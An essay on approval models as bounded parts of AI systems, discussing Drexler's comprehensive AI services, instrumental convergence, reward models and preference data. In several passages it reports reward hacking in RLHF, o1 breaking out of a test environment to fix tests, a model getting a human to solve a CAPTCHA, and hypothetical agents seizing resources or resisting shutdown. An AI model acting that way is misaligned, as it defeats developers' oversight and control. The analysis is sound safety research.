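# Predicting human approval as a bounded component of safe AI systems

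## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An approval model is a trained AI system that takes a description of an action or event and predicts how people would judge it. Some writers on AI safety have proposed adding such a model to a larger AI system, alongside the parts that plan and act, to inform that system about what people would accept.

Suppose a hospital has to cut its costs, and its managers ask an AI planner for options. The planner suggests three: buy drugs jointly with two neighbouring hospitals, send surgical patients home a day earlier, or stop paying for interpreters. A separate model does nothing but predict how people would react to each option. It predicts that hardly anyone would mind the joint buying, that opinion would split over early discharge, and that most people would object to losing the interpreters. The managers look at the options and predictions together,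 then decide.

The separate model's job ends once it has made its predictions. Its task is *bounded*, meaning that its output, resources and time are limited and its success does not depend on the state of the world afterwards. The model could know a great deal about medicine, grief, money and local politics, but it would use that knowledge only to make three short predictions.

### Drexler's version

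K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The proposal is part of a much broader thesis. Drexler argues that AI far more capable than people could come as a large collection of services, each doing some task with limited time and resources, and that developing new services could itself be one of those services. Much of the earlier writing had assumed that a machine this capable would be a single agent pursuing its own goal.

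Drexler discusses approval models in only a few pages of the report. He starts from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that most of what people have written records someone's actions and someone else's opinion of them. He reasons that machine learning on that record could produce broad models of what people approve of, disapprove of and disagree about. Designers could then use the predictions as commonsense defaults and as constraints on both a system's long-term plans and its immediate actions.

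The year before, in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler had described the arrangement more plainly. A system planning an action can query the model about what people would think of the result. The model predicts whether people would care and, if so, whether they would broadly agree that the result is bad, broadly agree that it is good, or be divided. Drexler also relayed an observation by Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind that the classic disaster stories assume a superintelligence with no common sense. A planner that can consult a good approval model would at least have access to some common sense.

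Drexler separates predicting what people would think of an event from predicting the event itself, and an approval model does only the former. If the early-discharge plan would send more patients back to the emergency room but its description leaves that out, the model predicts opinion about a plan without that problem. It can catch a plan whose intended results are objectionable, but it will miss harm that nobody foresaw. Drexler also acknowledges that the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

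Drexler described one layout for the larger system in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Generative models compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from systems that compete to find faults. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in steps, with a set budget and schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. An approval model would fit most naturally among the systems that advise people on which plan to choose, as it does in the hospital.

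### The worry about goal-directed agents

The layout makes most sense when compared with the picture Drexler wanted to replace. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is a standard statement of that picture and builds on two papers Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, argues for two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) can vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals call for similar means. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually get further if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, and gains intelligence, better technology and more resources.

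Bostrom's example is an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It can calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy without limit. Even without any hostility towards people, it has a reason to remove them, because they might switch it off and because their bodies and cities are physical resources it could use. It cooperates while cooperation yields more digits and stops when cooperation yields fewer.

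Drexler accepts both theses but disputes how widely they apply. The agent with the pi goal benefits from power and survival because there is always another digit to compute. A translation system's task ends when the sentence is translated, so any effort to secure its own future would waste computation, which its developers have good reason to cut. He also argues from the orthogonality thesis that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a very intelligent system can have a small, finite task.

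Bostrom anticipated part of this in a footnote about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep gathering resources to recount and test them, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. A finite goal therefore doesn't guarantee finite behaviour. But Bostrom's argument applies only if acquiring the resources has no relevant cost to the agent. Drexler's tasks have to finish without undue cost or delay, so excessive rechecking would count against the system. The disagreement then shifts to whether designers can impose such limits and ensure that they hold.

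He restated his position in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He writes there that convergence arguments are correct given their conditions, the main one being that a system acts on final goals rather than just being able to reason about them. He grants that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour, but argues that some ways of building very capable systems avoid the dangerous kind, and that showing this is enough to answer anyone who thinks the danger is inevitable. The logic seems right, but the conclusion is modest because it leaves open whether developers will choose those designs.

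### Training, reward and reward hacking

Engineers build approval models by machine learning. They train a program on examples rather than writing rules for the task. Each example pairs an input with the output they want. The program has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A *loss* is a number that measures how far the program's output is from the wanted one, and training changes the parameters a little at a time to lower it. For an approval model, the input might be a description of an event and the wanted output a record of what people thought of it.

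*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks for which nobody can write down the right output in advance. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The word "reward" is slightly misleading because, as Drexler points out, it is a signal that steers training, and the trained system need not seek reward.

In a video game the reward can simply be the points. A helpful answer to a question about back pain comes with no points attached, and for cases like this researchers developed *learning from human feedback*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a model to give every answer a score R, on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring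 answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either. If answer A's score is higher by 2, the model predicts a chance of about 88% that the person picks A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. When A leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the person picked A and about 2.13 if they picked B, so confident mistakes change the parameters most.

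After this training, the model can score new answers in place of human raters, and in far greater numbers than they could. A second system then learns from the scores by reinforcement. An approval model used this way is called a *reward model*. It is narrower than the model Drexler had in mind, because it predicts which of two answers a rater would pick rather than how society at large would react to an action or event.

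A reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the standard design. The model gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty, even where human preferences are uncertain, and it can learn to reward features that merely happened to accompany the preferred answers. For instance, if the preferred answers in the examples tended to be longer, length alone may raise the score.

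*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing and observed the typical pattern. When a reward model was the only training signal, the reward model's score kept rising throughout training, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

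The hospital's planner is not in this position, because it never learns from the approval model's predictions. If the engineers started to train it on those predictions, the approval model would become a reward model, and the planner would get better at producing whatever raises predicted approval, including both better plans and more attractive descriptions of bad plans.

### How the idea developed

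In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action that their overseer (the person or group whose judgement counts) would rate highest on consideration. Drexler, whose own report followed in 2019, cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and co-authors as showing that a reinforcement learning system can learn to predict a human observer's approval, and so master difficult tasks without a specified goal. Researchers now usually cite that paper and a 2020 paper by Stiennon and co-authors for reward models, which became a common tool for training language models. By October 2026 the field had partly moved away from reward models. Baldo and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for language models has moved towards verifiable rewards, which are based on checking the answer itself, because training can continue much longer on them before it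 goes wrong.

That shift is some evidence against relying on approval models as training signals. It is weaker evidence that they are unnecessary, because no program can check whether it is acceptable to leave patients without an interpreter.

### Three claims and an objection

Drexler's proposal combines three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next.

- Predicting approval is a bounded task. This could fail if the limits on the task gave way once engineers joined the model to other systems, or if a system trained only to predict acquired aims of its own along the way.
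- A model that predicts approval is useful to a larger system. This depends on accuracy, particularly for plans unlike anything in the training examples, and on the larger system describing its plans fully.
- The larger system is safer for having the model. A predictor could be bounded and accurate and still make matters worse, depending on who uses it and how.

A reason to doubt the claim about safety comes from Drexler's own 2018 talk. He expected models of human concerns to arrive anyway, because companies want to sell things, political operators want to sway people, and the underlying technology is the same. *Book Review*, an essay about Drexler's report on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a related worry of Christiano's. AI services may be much better at measurable aims, such as clicks or profit, than at vague ones, such as giving a site's users something of real value. An approval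 model might help here because it turns a vague aim into a number, but that number is a proxy, so reward hacking becomes possible again.

The main objection to the proposal is that people sometimes approve of things they should not, because they are hurried, mistaken or deceived. An accurate approval model will predict those approvals too. A system that searches for whatever scores highest, or learns from the scores, will tend to find those cases.

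Drexler makes a similar point in his recent *The Resource Frame*. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which selects for being useful and pleasing to humans. This selection pressure is his primary concern, ahead of agents that compete for survival. His examples are social media algorithms and recommendation systems, which cause harm by doing what their developers selected them to do. A model that predicts approval well would give that selection a more exact target, though Drexler does not discuss approval models in that piece.

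## What makes a task bounded, and whether joined tasks stay bounded

Drexler's standard example of a bounded task is machine translation, which meets all the conditions on output, resources, time and what success depends on. The system translates a letter from German into English with a fixed amount of computing power and a second or two to finish. A person judges the translation by comparing the two letters, and the result doesn't depend on what the recipient does next.

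A task can fail just one of these conditions. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking to him around 1990 that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The output is only a list of moves, but nothing limits the computing used to produce them.

| Task | Output | Resources and time | What settles success |
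|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | One text | Fixed | Comparing two texts |
| Predict how people would judge a plan | One judgement | Fixed | Comparing the prediction with people's answers |
| Play the best possible game of chess | A list of moves | No limit | The quality of the moves |
| Suggest ways to cut a hospital's costs, with a score for the suggestions | Three plans | Fixed | The managers' reading of the plans |
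| Suggest ways to cut a hospital's costs, with a score for the savings | Three plans | Fixed | The hospital's accounts a year later |

The last two rows could describe the same three plans. But if engineers train the planner on next year's accounts, training will favour any suggestion that lowers costs, including one that works only because the managers misunderstood it. If they score the plans as written, the accounts don't influence the planner, though a bad plan can then get the top score because it reads well. So whether a task is bounded depends on how people set and score it, as well as on the machine that does it.

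### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

One way to keep a system's work narrow is to limit what it knows. Drexler proposed a version of this in an earlier Oxford report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). Developers would control what each specialist system learns, so that one for designing hypersonic aircraft would know a great deal about heat and airflow and nothing about politics. The restriction can be quite firm, because no system, however intelligent, can guess the vocabulary of a language it has never encountered.

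Developers cannot build an approval model this way, because predicting how patients would feel about losing their interpreters requires knowing something about illness, immigration and embarrassment. A perfect translator would likewise need to know about sport, history, chemistry and human motives, because people write letters about all of them.

Drexler gives the example of Google's translation systems, which were trained on tens of millions of pairs of sentences. One version handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than a system for a single pair (278 million), and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Researchers found that its internal encodings of sentences with the same meaning were close together, whatever the language. The system had learned something like a representation of meaning, but it still only translated text.

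People trained translation models without first writing down what translation is. The training examples, the loss and the limits on computing together define the task. The same would be true of approval, so developers would not need to settle the long philosophical debate about what it is.

Broad knowledge does affect what else someone could do with the system. Drexler thinks the kind of understanding that would go into an approval model could bring enormous risks if it instead served a corporation that runs itself and maximises profit without constraint.

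### Why a finite goal is not enough

A bounded task is different from a bounded utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The function is bounded if the numbers never go above some limit.

Bostrom describes an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if at least 32 paperclips exist and 0 if not, so its expected utility is the probability that they exist, which cannot exceed 1. If there is a 1% chance that it miscounted, and each recheck halves the remaining chance of error, the first recheck adds 0.005 to its expected utility, and the next three add 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

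If each recheck lowers the agent's score by 0.001, the agent does three and stops, because a fourth would gain less than the penalty. The penalty has to cover everything the agent might use. If rechecking is penalized but building a factory to do the rechecking is not, the agent builds the factory.

Even with sensible prices, this agent's utility depends on what happens to the paperclips. If somebody comes to melt them down, stopping that person raises its expected utility, and it will do so if the price is low enough. The score of a translator judged only on its text doesn't depend on what happens to the letter.

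### Predicting approval as a bounded task

Approval prediction fits the definition well because it takes in a description and returns a judgement. Suppose the approval model predicts that 65% of people would object to losing the interpreters, and a survey finds that 72% do. The loss depends only on the gap between those two numbers, not on anything that happens afterwards. Drexler lists approval prediction with other tasks of the same form: predicting a translation from a text, the next state of a system from its present one, or the outcome of an action. Each finished model can be a fixed function, which gives the same output for the same input and carries nothing over to the next question.

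The human answers have to be independent of the prediction. If the hospital announces that most people will object and runs its survey the week after, the announcement may change the result. A model that keeps learning from such surveys could get a lower loss from predictions that help make themselves true. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a similar effect with navigation apps, which only suggest routes but have so many users following them that they change the traffic they are predicting. Developers can avoid the problem by training on answers from people who never saw the model's output.

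A bounded task can also be too hard to do well, and Drexler concedes this difficulty for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Approval is easy to predict for a self-driving car, because nearly everyone disapproves of hitting a cyclist. It is harder to predict for a national policy on hospital interpreters, because people disagree about the policy, many disapprove of what others want, and the effects would take years to appear. Drexler says a broad approval model would have to account for such differences, including how people judge one another's preferences. He expects the classic problems of matching AI to human values to return for such tasks, but he thinks a concrete model of what people find acceptable would ease some of them, such as a system satisfying the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted.

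The model will still return its prediction about the interpreter policy on time and within budget, but those limits don't make the prediction good. For a policy with effects over twenty years, even the survey answers used to judge the prediction may be poor guesses.

### Would a powerful system keep to its task?

Drexler's argument that joined bounded tasks would stay bounded has three premises: strong optimisation for a limited task penalises activity outside the task, optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and high intelligence does not have to come with open-ended goals.

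Drexler explains the premise about penalties by comparing vehicles. Engineers who optimise a car for racing end up with one that cannot carry a load of passengers. In AI, abilities that a task does not need take up parameters and computing time. If developers penalise the use of both, training tends to remove those abilities. The penalty doesn't have to match the real cost of the computing, so developers can set it high to shape the system. Drexler writes that components optimised this way will have no spare capacity to think about taking over the world.

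For this, he requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes resource use and unintended effects that people care about. The penalty for unintended effects is a little circular here, because developers need some model of human approval to know which effects people care about. When they are building the approval model itself, they have to rely instead on the penalty for resource use and on the narrowness of the output.

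The premise also seems to suggest that each task will get its own lean system, but developers now mostly train one very large general model, usually called a foundation model, and adapt it to particular jobs with a small amount of further training. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses invented numbers to show why building a separate specialist for every task is wasteful when training is very expensive (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for the whole collection of systems). Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion the first way and about $1.01 trillion the second.

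When Drexler looked back on his report in 2023, he accepted much of this. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different services. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to specialise.

For an approval model, this means that developers would probably start from a general model that can also write software and plan a marketing campaign, and much of that ability would survive the adaptation. Running costs would still favor a narrower model. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, developers will compress models after adapting them because smaller ones are cheaper to run, and an approval model that has to judge every candidate plan would run very often. But compression could also remove the obscure knowledge the model needs to judge unusual plans, where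 a warning matters most. Overall, the premise about penalties looks half right, because cost tends to limit the effort a system spends outside its task but does not guarantee that the system lacks the ability to do other things.

The premise about building matters because even if an approval model is bounded, the system that produced it could be dangerous if it has an open-ended goal of producing better ones. Drexler answers that designing an AI system for a given task, on given machines and in an acceptably short time, involves no open-ended activity in the world. The same holds for designing the systems that do this design work. No service needs to seek to expand its own capabilities, because the services that develop it do that work.

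Any single job of building an approval model seems bounded, such as "Build the best approval model you can from these 100,000 human answers, with this much computing, by Friday." It stops being bounded if the developers let the building system collect its own answers. The system then has to choose whom to ask and how to word the questions, and it can lower its loss by asking easy questions as well as by building a better model. Improvement also has no natural end, so when each job finishes, someone has to decide whether to start another and how much to spend on it. Drexler wants people to set objectives and monitor results from outside the research loop, so that they don't slow it down. This leaves the decision to people only if they are willing to refuse another job.

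The premise about goals rests on the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is a claim about what is possible, not about which goals a particular way of training tends to produce. *Book Review* raises this difficulty. If developers trained a general reasoner by having it compete in simulated worlds, somewhat as evolution produced people, agents might turn out to be easier to make than services. Whether training on a bounded loss produces a system without aims of its own is therefore an empirical question.

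### When bounded parts form a loop

Drexler expects much of AI's value to come from joining services together. He warned early on, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, that developers could combine safe components into a risky system, and that they would need to study the properties of the whole as well as the parts.

Suppose the hospital adds a third system that carries out the managers' chosen plan by sending emails and changing rosters. The managers then get busy, and an engineer connects the three systems directly. Every Monday the planner reads a log of the previous week and proposes twenty changes. The software drops the changes that the approval model scores badly and passes the best remaining one to the third system, which carries it out and records the result in the log. The standing instruction is to keep costs below a target.

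Every call to the planner still ends within seconds, and the approval model still only predicts. But the loop has a memory (the log), a way to search for plans, and a goal with no end date. If the log shows that one committee keeps reversing the changes, plans that reduce that committee's role will start to look useful for reaching the goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to the loop, though not to any of its parts.

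Drexler replies that a set of rational systems need not behave as one rational agent. People usually expect a single maximiser because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. The theorem also concerns one agent at a time. There is no standard way to add several agents' utilities into one, and agents with separate aims can reach a result that all of them like less than some alternative. Developers can make use of separate aims by having some systems propose plans and others look for faults in them.

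This shows that joined services need not form a single agent, but the hospital loop comes close to being one. It has one target, and every part except the approval model works towards it. The approval model hinders only unpopular plans, and few people outside the hospital will have strong feelings about a committee. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, that unintended agent-like behaviour among services needs further study, and that systems people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals such as making money present particularly difficult problems.

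His remedies are mostly about how developers arrange the parts. They can use fixed copies of each system that remember nothing from earlier jobs, give different systems different information, and run many competing proposers and critics, so that collusion would need all of them to cooperate. These measures depend on the systems being different from one another. As *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* notes, most important systems now descend from a handful of foundation models, and a flaw in one of those could appear in everything built on it. A planner and an approval model with the same ancestor might share a blind spot. (The post adds that having so few developers also makes the whole business easier to control, which may roughly cancel this out.)

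Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, put the objection differently in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete. He thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a single unified agent if they are weak.

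Part of Ngo's case is that many complex tasks don't split up neatly. While writing his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and general background, and which changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how separate services would divide that work. If developers let the parts and their connections emerge from training, the system may perform better, but then nobody can say what each part is for. Ngo compares calling such parts services to calling each lobe of the human brain a service.

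Ngo also asks what will combine the services when a new task comes along. A system that can do this for arbitrary tasks needs a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also have to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans, which is hard to square with a limit on time. Ngo guesses that Drexler would break the coordinating job into bounded services as well. Drexler does write something like this in his report, where he describes asking users what they want, choosing systems, supplying resources and checking quality as all bounded in scope and duration. Ngo says the real disagreement would then be about whether such an arrangement could compete.

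Approval models fit Drexler's scheme fairly well, because they do a specific, known task and people can read both the input and the output. Planners and coordinators are much harder to fit into it. A developer could have an approval model that is bounded by any reasonable standard inside a system that is not bounded.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, shows how a planner could bring this about without any aims of its own. If someone asks it for the best realistic plan given the resources they control, those resources include the planner itself, which may be unusually good at the job. The best plan may therefore be to let the planner run things. An approval model would not necessarily predict disapproval, because many people would be happy to hand over the work.

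### Why buyers may prefer agents

Branwen mainly argues that people will want agents even if tools are available. A tool here is a system that only provides information for people to act on. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps as his model. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky noted that a tool and an agent could share the same first step, calculating the action that scores highest on some measure. The tool then displays the action, while the agent carries it out. He found this reassuring because programmers can choose to build the tool, but they can just as easily choose to build the agent.

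The economic part of Branwen's argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing. If people account for a share h of the time each decision takes, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so improving the program can at most double the overall speed. In the hospital, the planner needs one minute and the managers meet once a week, so people account for all but about a ten-thousandth of the delay. Almost all the time that could be saved would therefore come from removing the managers rather than from a faster planner.

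People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes chess contests in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

He also argues that an agent should learn more and reason better than a tool, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to look something up. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

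This part is weaker as an objection to bounded tasks, because Branwen counts many things as actions. One of his examples is attention, a technique that greatly improved machine translation by letting a neural network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input. A translator that uses attention makes choices while it works, but it still takes in one text and returns another, with a fixed budget and a score that depends only on the text. Developers can get this sort of gain and stay within Drexler's definition. A bounded system does have to give up the gains that come from acting on the outside world, such as running experiments or negotiating with suppliers.

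Drexler argues that the incentives to build general agents are weaker than they look. Customers want cars driven, theorems proved and patients cared for, and a collection of services can do all of that. Separate components are also easier to test. Developers can test a model of human preferences by itself, without considering whether a larger agent has a reason to deceive them. But he also says that services would lower the barriers to building general agents, and that people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it.

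I think Branwen has the better of this where buyers want a result and would rather not supervise.

 

A manager who wants lower costs and doesn't much care how is asking for something closer to an agent than a service. Ngo argues that once a CEO can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the CEO. It may then merge the systems and give them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

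An approval model could even speed this up. Drexler intends it to support human oversight, but it is also the cheapest available substitute for a manager's opinion. A company under pressure to move faster might decide that predicted approval is close enough to actual approval.

By 2023 Drexler partly agreed with his critics. He wrote that the world still looked like one of AI services, but that language models suggested general agents were easier to develop than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to develop them. He also granted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build. He kept his view on value and safety, and said he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were better than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones.

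### General-purpose agents in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell general-purpose agents, much as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this makes business sense because users want AI that acts. It also claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers would prefer. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another is an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs.

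Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a general claim about drive, but they do illustrate a more specific problem. In the o1 case, the model was still pursuing its limited task, not some larger ambition, but the limits on how it could do the task failed, as with Minsky's chess machine.

These agents also bear on the argument about composition, because developers build them by repeating a step that, on its own, has the same form as Drexler's translator. At each step, a language model receives a text containing the instructions and the results so far, and returns another text. An ordinary program carries out any command in that text and adds the result to the next input. Developers also often train such systems on the outcome of a whole run, such as whether a piece of software works at the end, and success then does depend on the state of things after many steps.

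Most of these agents still work on jobs that end. Someone asks for a repair to a program and gets it, which looks much like a service from the outside. The agents may stop looking like services if their jobs get longer or if someone gives them standing instructions like the hospital's.

An approval model can work alongside an agent of this kind and remain bounded, as long as developers never train it on the results of the agent's runs. The approval model's limits do not carry over to the agent, so developers have to set a separate budget, deadline and list of permitted actions for the whole loop. Drexler's 2025 layout has limits at that level, since every plan has a set budget and schedule.

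## How a model of human approval is built and how accurate it is

An approval model that only predicts approval can still predict it badly. Its accuracy depends a good deal on choices its developers make before training, beginning with exactly what it should predict.

### Deciding what to predict

Suppose the hospital's managers ask what people would think of losing the interpreters. Patients who speak little English would object more than the town as a whole. Many residents have never needed an interpreter, so they might barely react at first, then object strongly after hearing about a patient who signed a consent form without understanding it. Some might call the decision reasonable given the budget and still be appalled by its consequences.

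Developers have to decide whose judgement to predict, whether to predict that person's first reaction or their judgement after some thought, and whether the judgement concerns the action or its results. Each choice requires different training answers. A model trained on quick ratings from paid strangers will predict that kind of rating, even if its developers describe it as something broader. Christiano's approval-directed agents depend on the rating an overseer would give after some thought, which takes longer to collect.

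Drexler makes one of these choices explicitly, since his model judges events and leaves another system or a person to forecast them. For the early-discharge plan, say a forecaster gives a 70% chance that few patients come back to the emergency room and a 30% chance that many do. The approval model predicts that 60% of people would approve if few came back and 20% if many did. Together they give an expected approval of:

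0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

If the forecaster was wrong and the real chance of many returns is 60%, the figure drops to 36%. The approval model is correct in both calculations. Developers can therefore test the two parts separately, the approval model by describing events to people and recording their reactions, and the forecaster by waiting to see how many patients come back.

The 48% isn't quite the approval the plan itself would get, though. Plenty of people would object to running a 30% risk with surgical patients even if few of them came back. A developer who cares about that has to include the risks when describing the plan to the model, so that people are judging the decision to take them.

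### Where the examples come from

Russell's remark about the written record was Drexler's starting point. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell added films and the web to the sources and said a machine could learn from them "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Drexler's own list includes news, tweets, advice columns, sitcoms, CCTV footage, court records and works of moral philosophy. He estimates that such material reflects millions of person-years of real and imagined events.

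The record is large but skewed. Sitcoms are not a representative sample of life, and newspapers and courts mostly judge people after the result is known. A surgeon who takes a risk and loses the patient gets coverage that a surgeon who takes the same risk and saves the patient does not. A model trained mainly on such sources could predict whether people approve of an outcome when its users want to know whether people would approve of the decision.

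Russell also described *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system observes behaviour and works out what score that behaviour would raise. A household robot that sees its owner grind coffee beans every morning should conclude that coffee matters to the owner. Behaviour is evidence of what people pursue for themselves, which can differ from what they approve of in others.

The most direct method is to ask people. The Delphi project trained a model on 1.75 million human moral judgements. Most of these came from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

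Engineers who build reward models ask people about chatbot answers instead. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two such datasets. For HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of each answer in 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. For MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and said which they preferred, if either, and whether by a little or a lot. Comparisons avoid the problem that two people who find an answer equally helpful may give it different scores. Developers can also train reward models without recruiting raters. *WildReward* (2026) trained one on how people reacted in real conversations with chatbots, and it did about as well on standard tests as models trained in the usual way.

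None of these methods is designed to find cases the model gets wrong. Drexler suggests a public challenge to "fool the AI", in which people invent difficult cases and developers add the ones that produce wrong predictions to the training data. For example, a participant might propose that the hospital replace its interpreters with patients' own children, a plan that sounds thrifty and even warm on a quick reading. If the model predicts approval but real people object once they picture a nine-year-old translating a cancer diagnosis, developers would add the case to the training data.

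### Turning comparisons into scores

To learn from comparisons, most engineers use the formula given earlier for reward models, in which only the difference between two scores matters. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this formula in 1952.

Suppose the model scores joint drug buying at 1.2 and early discharge at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers joint buying. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks joint buying and 1.31 if they pick early discharge.

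Training then adjusts the scores, and adjusts them more after a surprising answer. Each choice of joint buying widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and each choice of early discharge narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 people in 100 choose joint buying, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore settles at the value that corresponds to the share of people choosing each option, provided the engineers train on every person's vote.

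Even a perfect model has a loss above zero when people disagree. If they split 73 to 27, the average loss can't go below about 0.58, and nobody can guess an individual's choice correctly more than 73% of the time.

The scores also have no zero point. If the engineers add 5 to every score, the gaps between scores stay the same, so the predictions do too. The scores can rank the hospital's three plans, but they cannot show that all three are unacceptable. A model meant to warn people needs a fixed reference, such as ratings on a scale with labelled ends, or comparisons with the option of doing nothing.

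### When people disagree

Ratings do have fixed points, but developers usually train a model to predict the average rating, which hides disagreement. If ten people rate a plan from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether all ten are indifferent and give it a 3 or five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. Comparisons have the same flaw, since a gap of zero can mean that nobody cares or that the town is evenly split. The hospital's managers would want to know which, because only the split plan would draw protests.

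Disagreement of this kind is common even over chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everybody was close to neutral. They also measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

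Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and mostly found differences of taste, although engineers have tended to treat such disagreement as noise caused by raters' mistakes. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively. For example, when the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters reasonably differed over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better.

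The usual training methods discard this information. Engineers often merge the votes on each pair into a single majority verdict, which leaves the minority votes out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained one model this way on the HelpSteer2 ratings. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and still scored them 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual vote shrank the gaps, but the model still gave one number per answer, so its scores still didn't show whether raters disagreed.

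One study trained models to predict a spread of ratings for each answer, so that they could learn how much people vary. It then checked how often a model ranked a randomly chosen pair of answers that people disagreed about as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. The models that predicted a spread did this 16 percentage points more often than standard ones.

The distinction between conflict and indifference matters for how a larger system uses the prediction. When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about differences in human values, he suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, and added that this could be difficult. A system can follow such a rule only if its approval model can distinguish the two cases.

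### Judges with written rubrics

A general-purpose large language model can also serve as an approval model without further training. Developers give it written scoring instructions, called a *rubric*, and ask it to rate each case. Anyone can read the rubric and propose changes to it.

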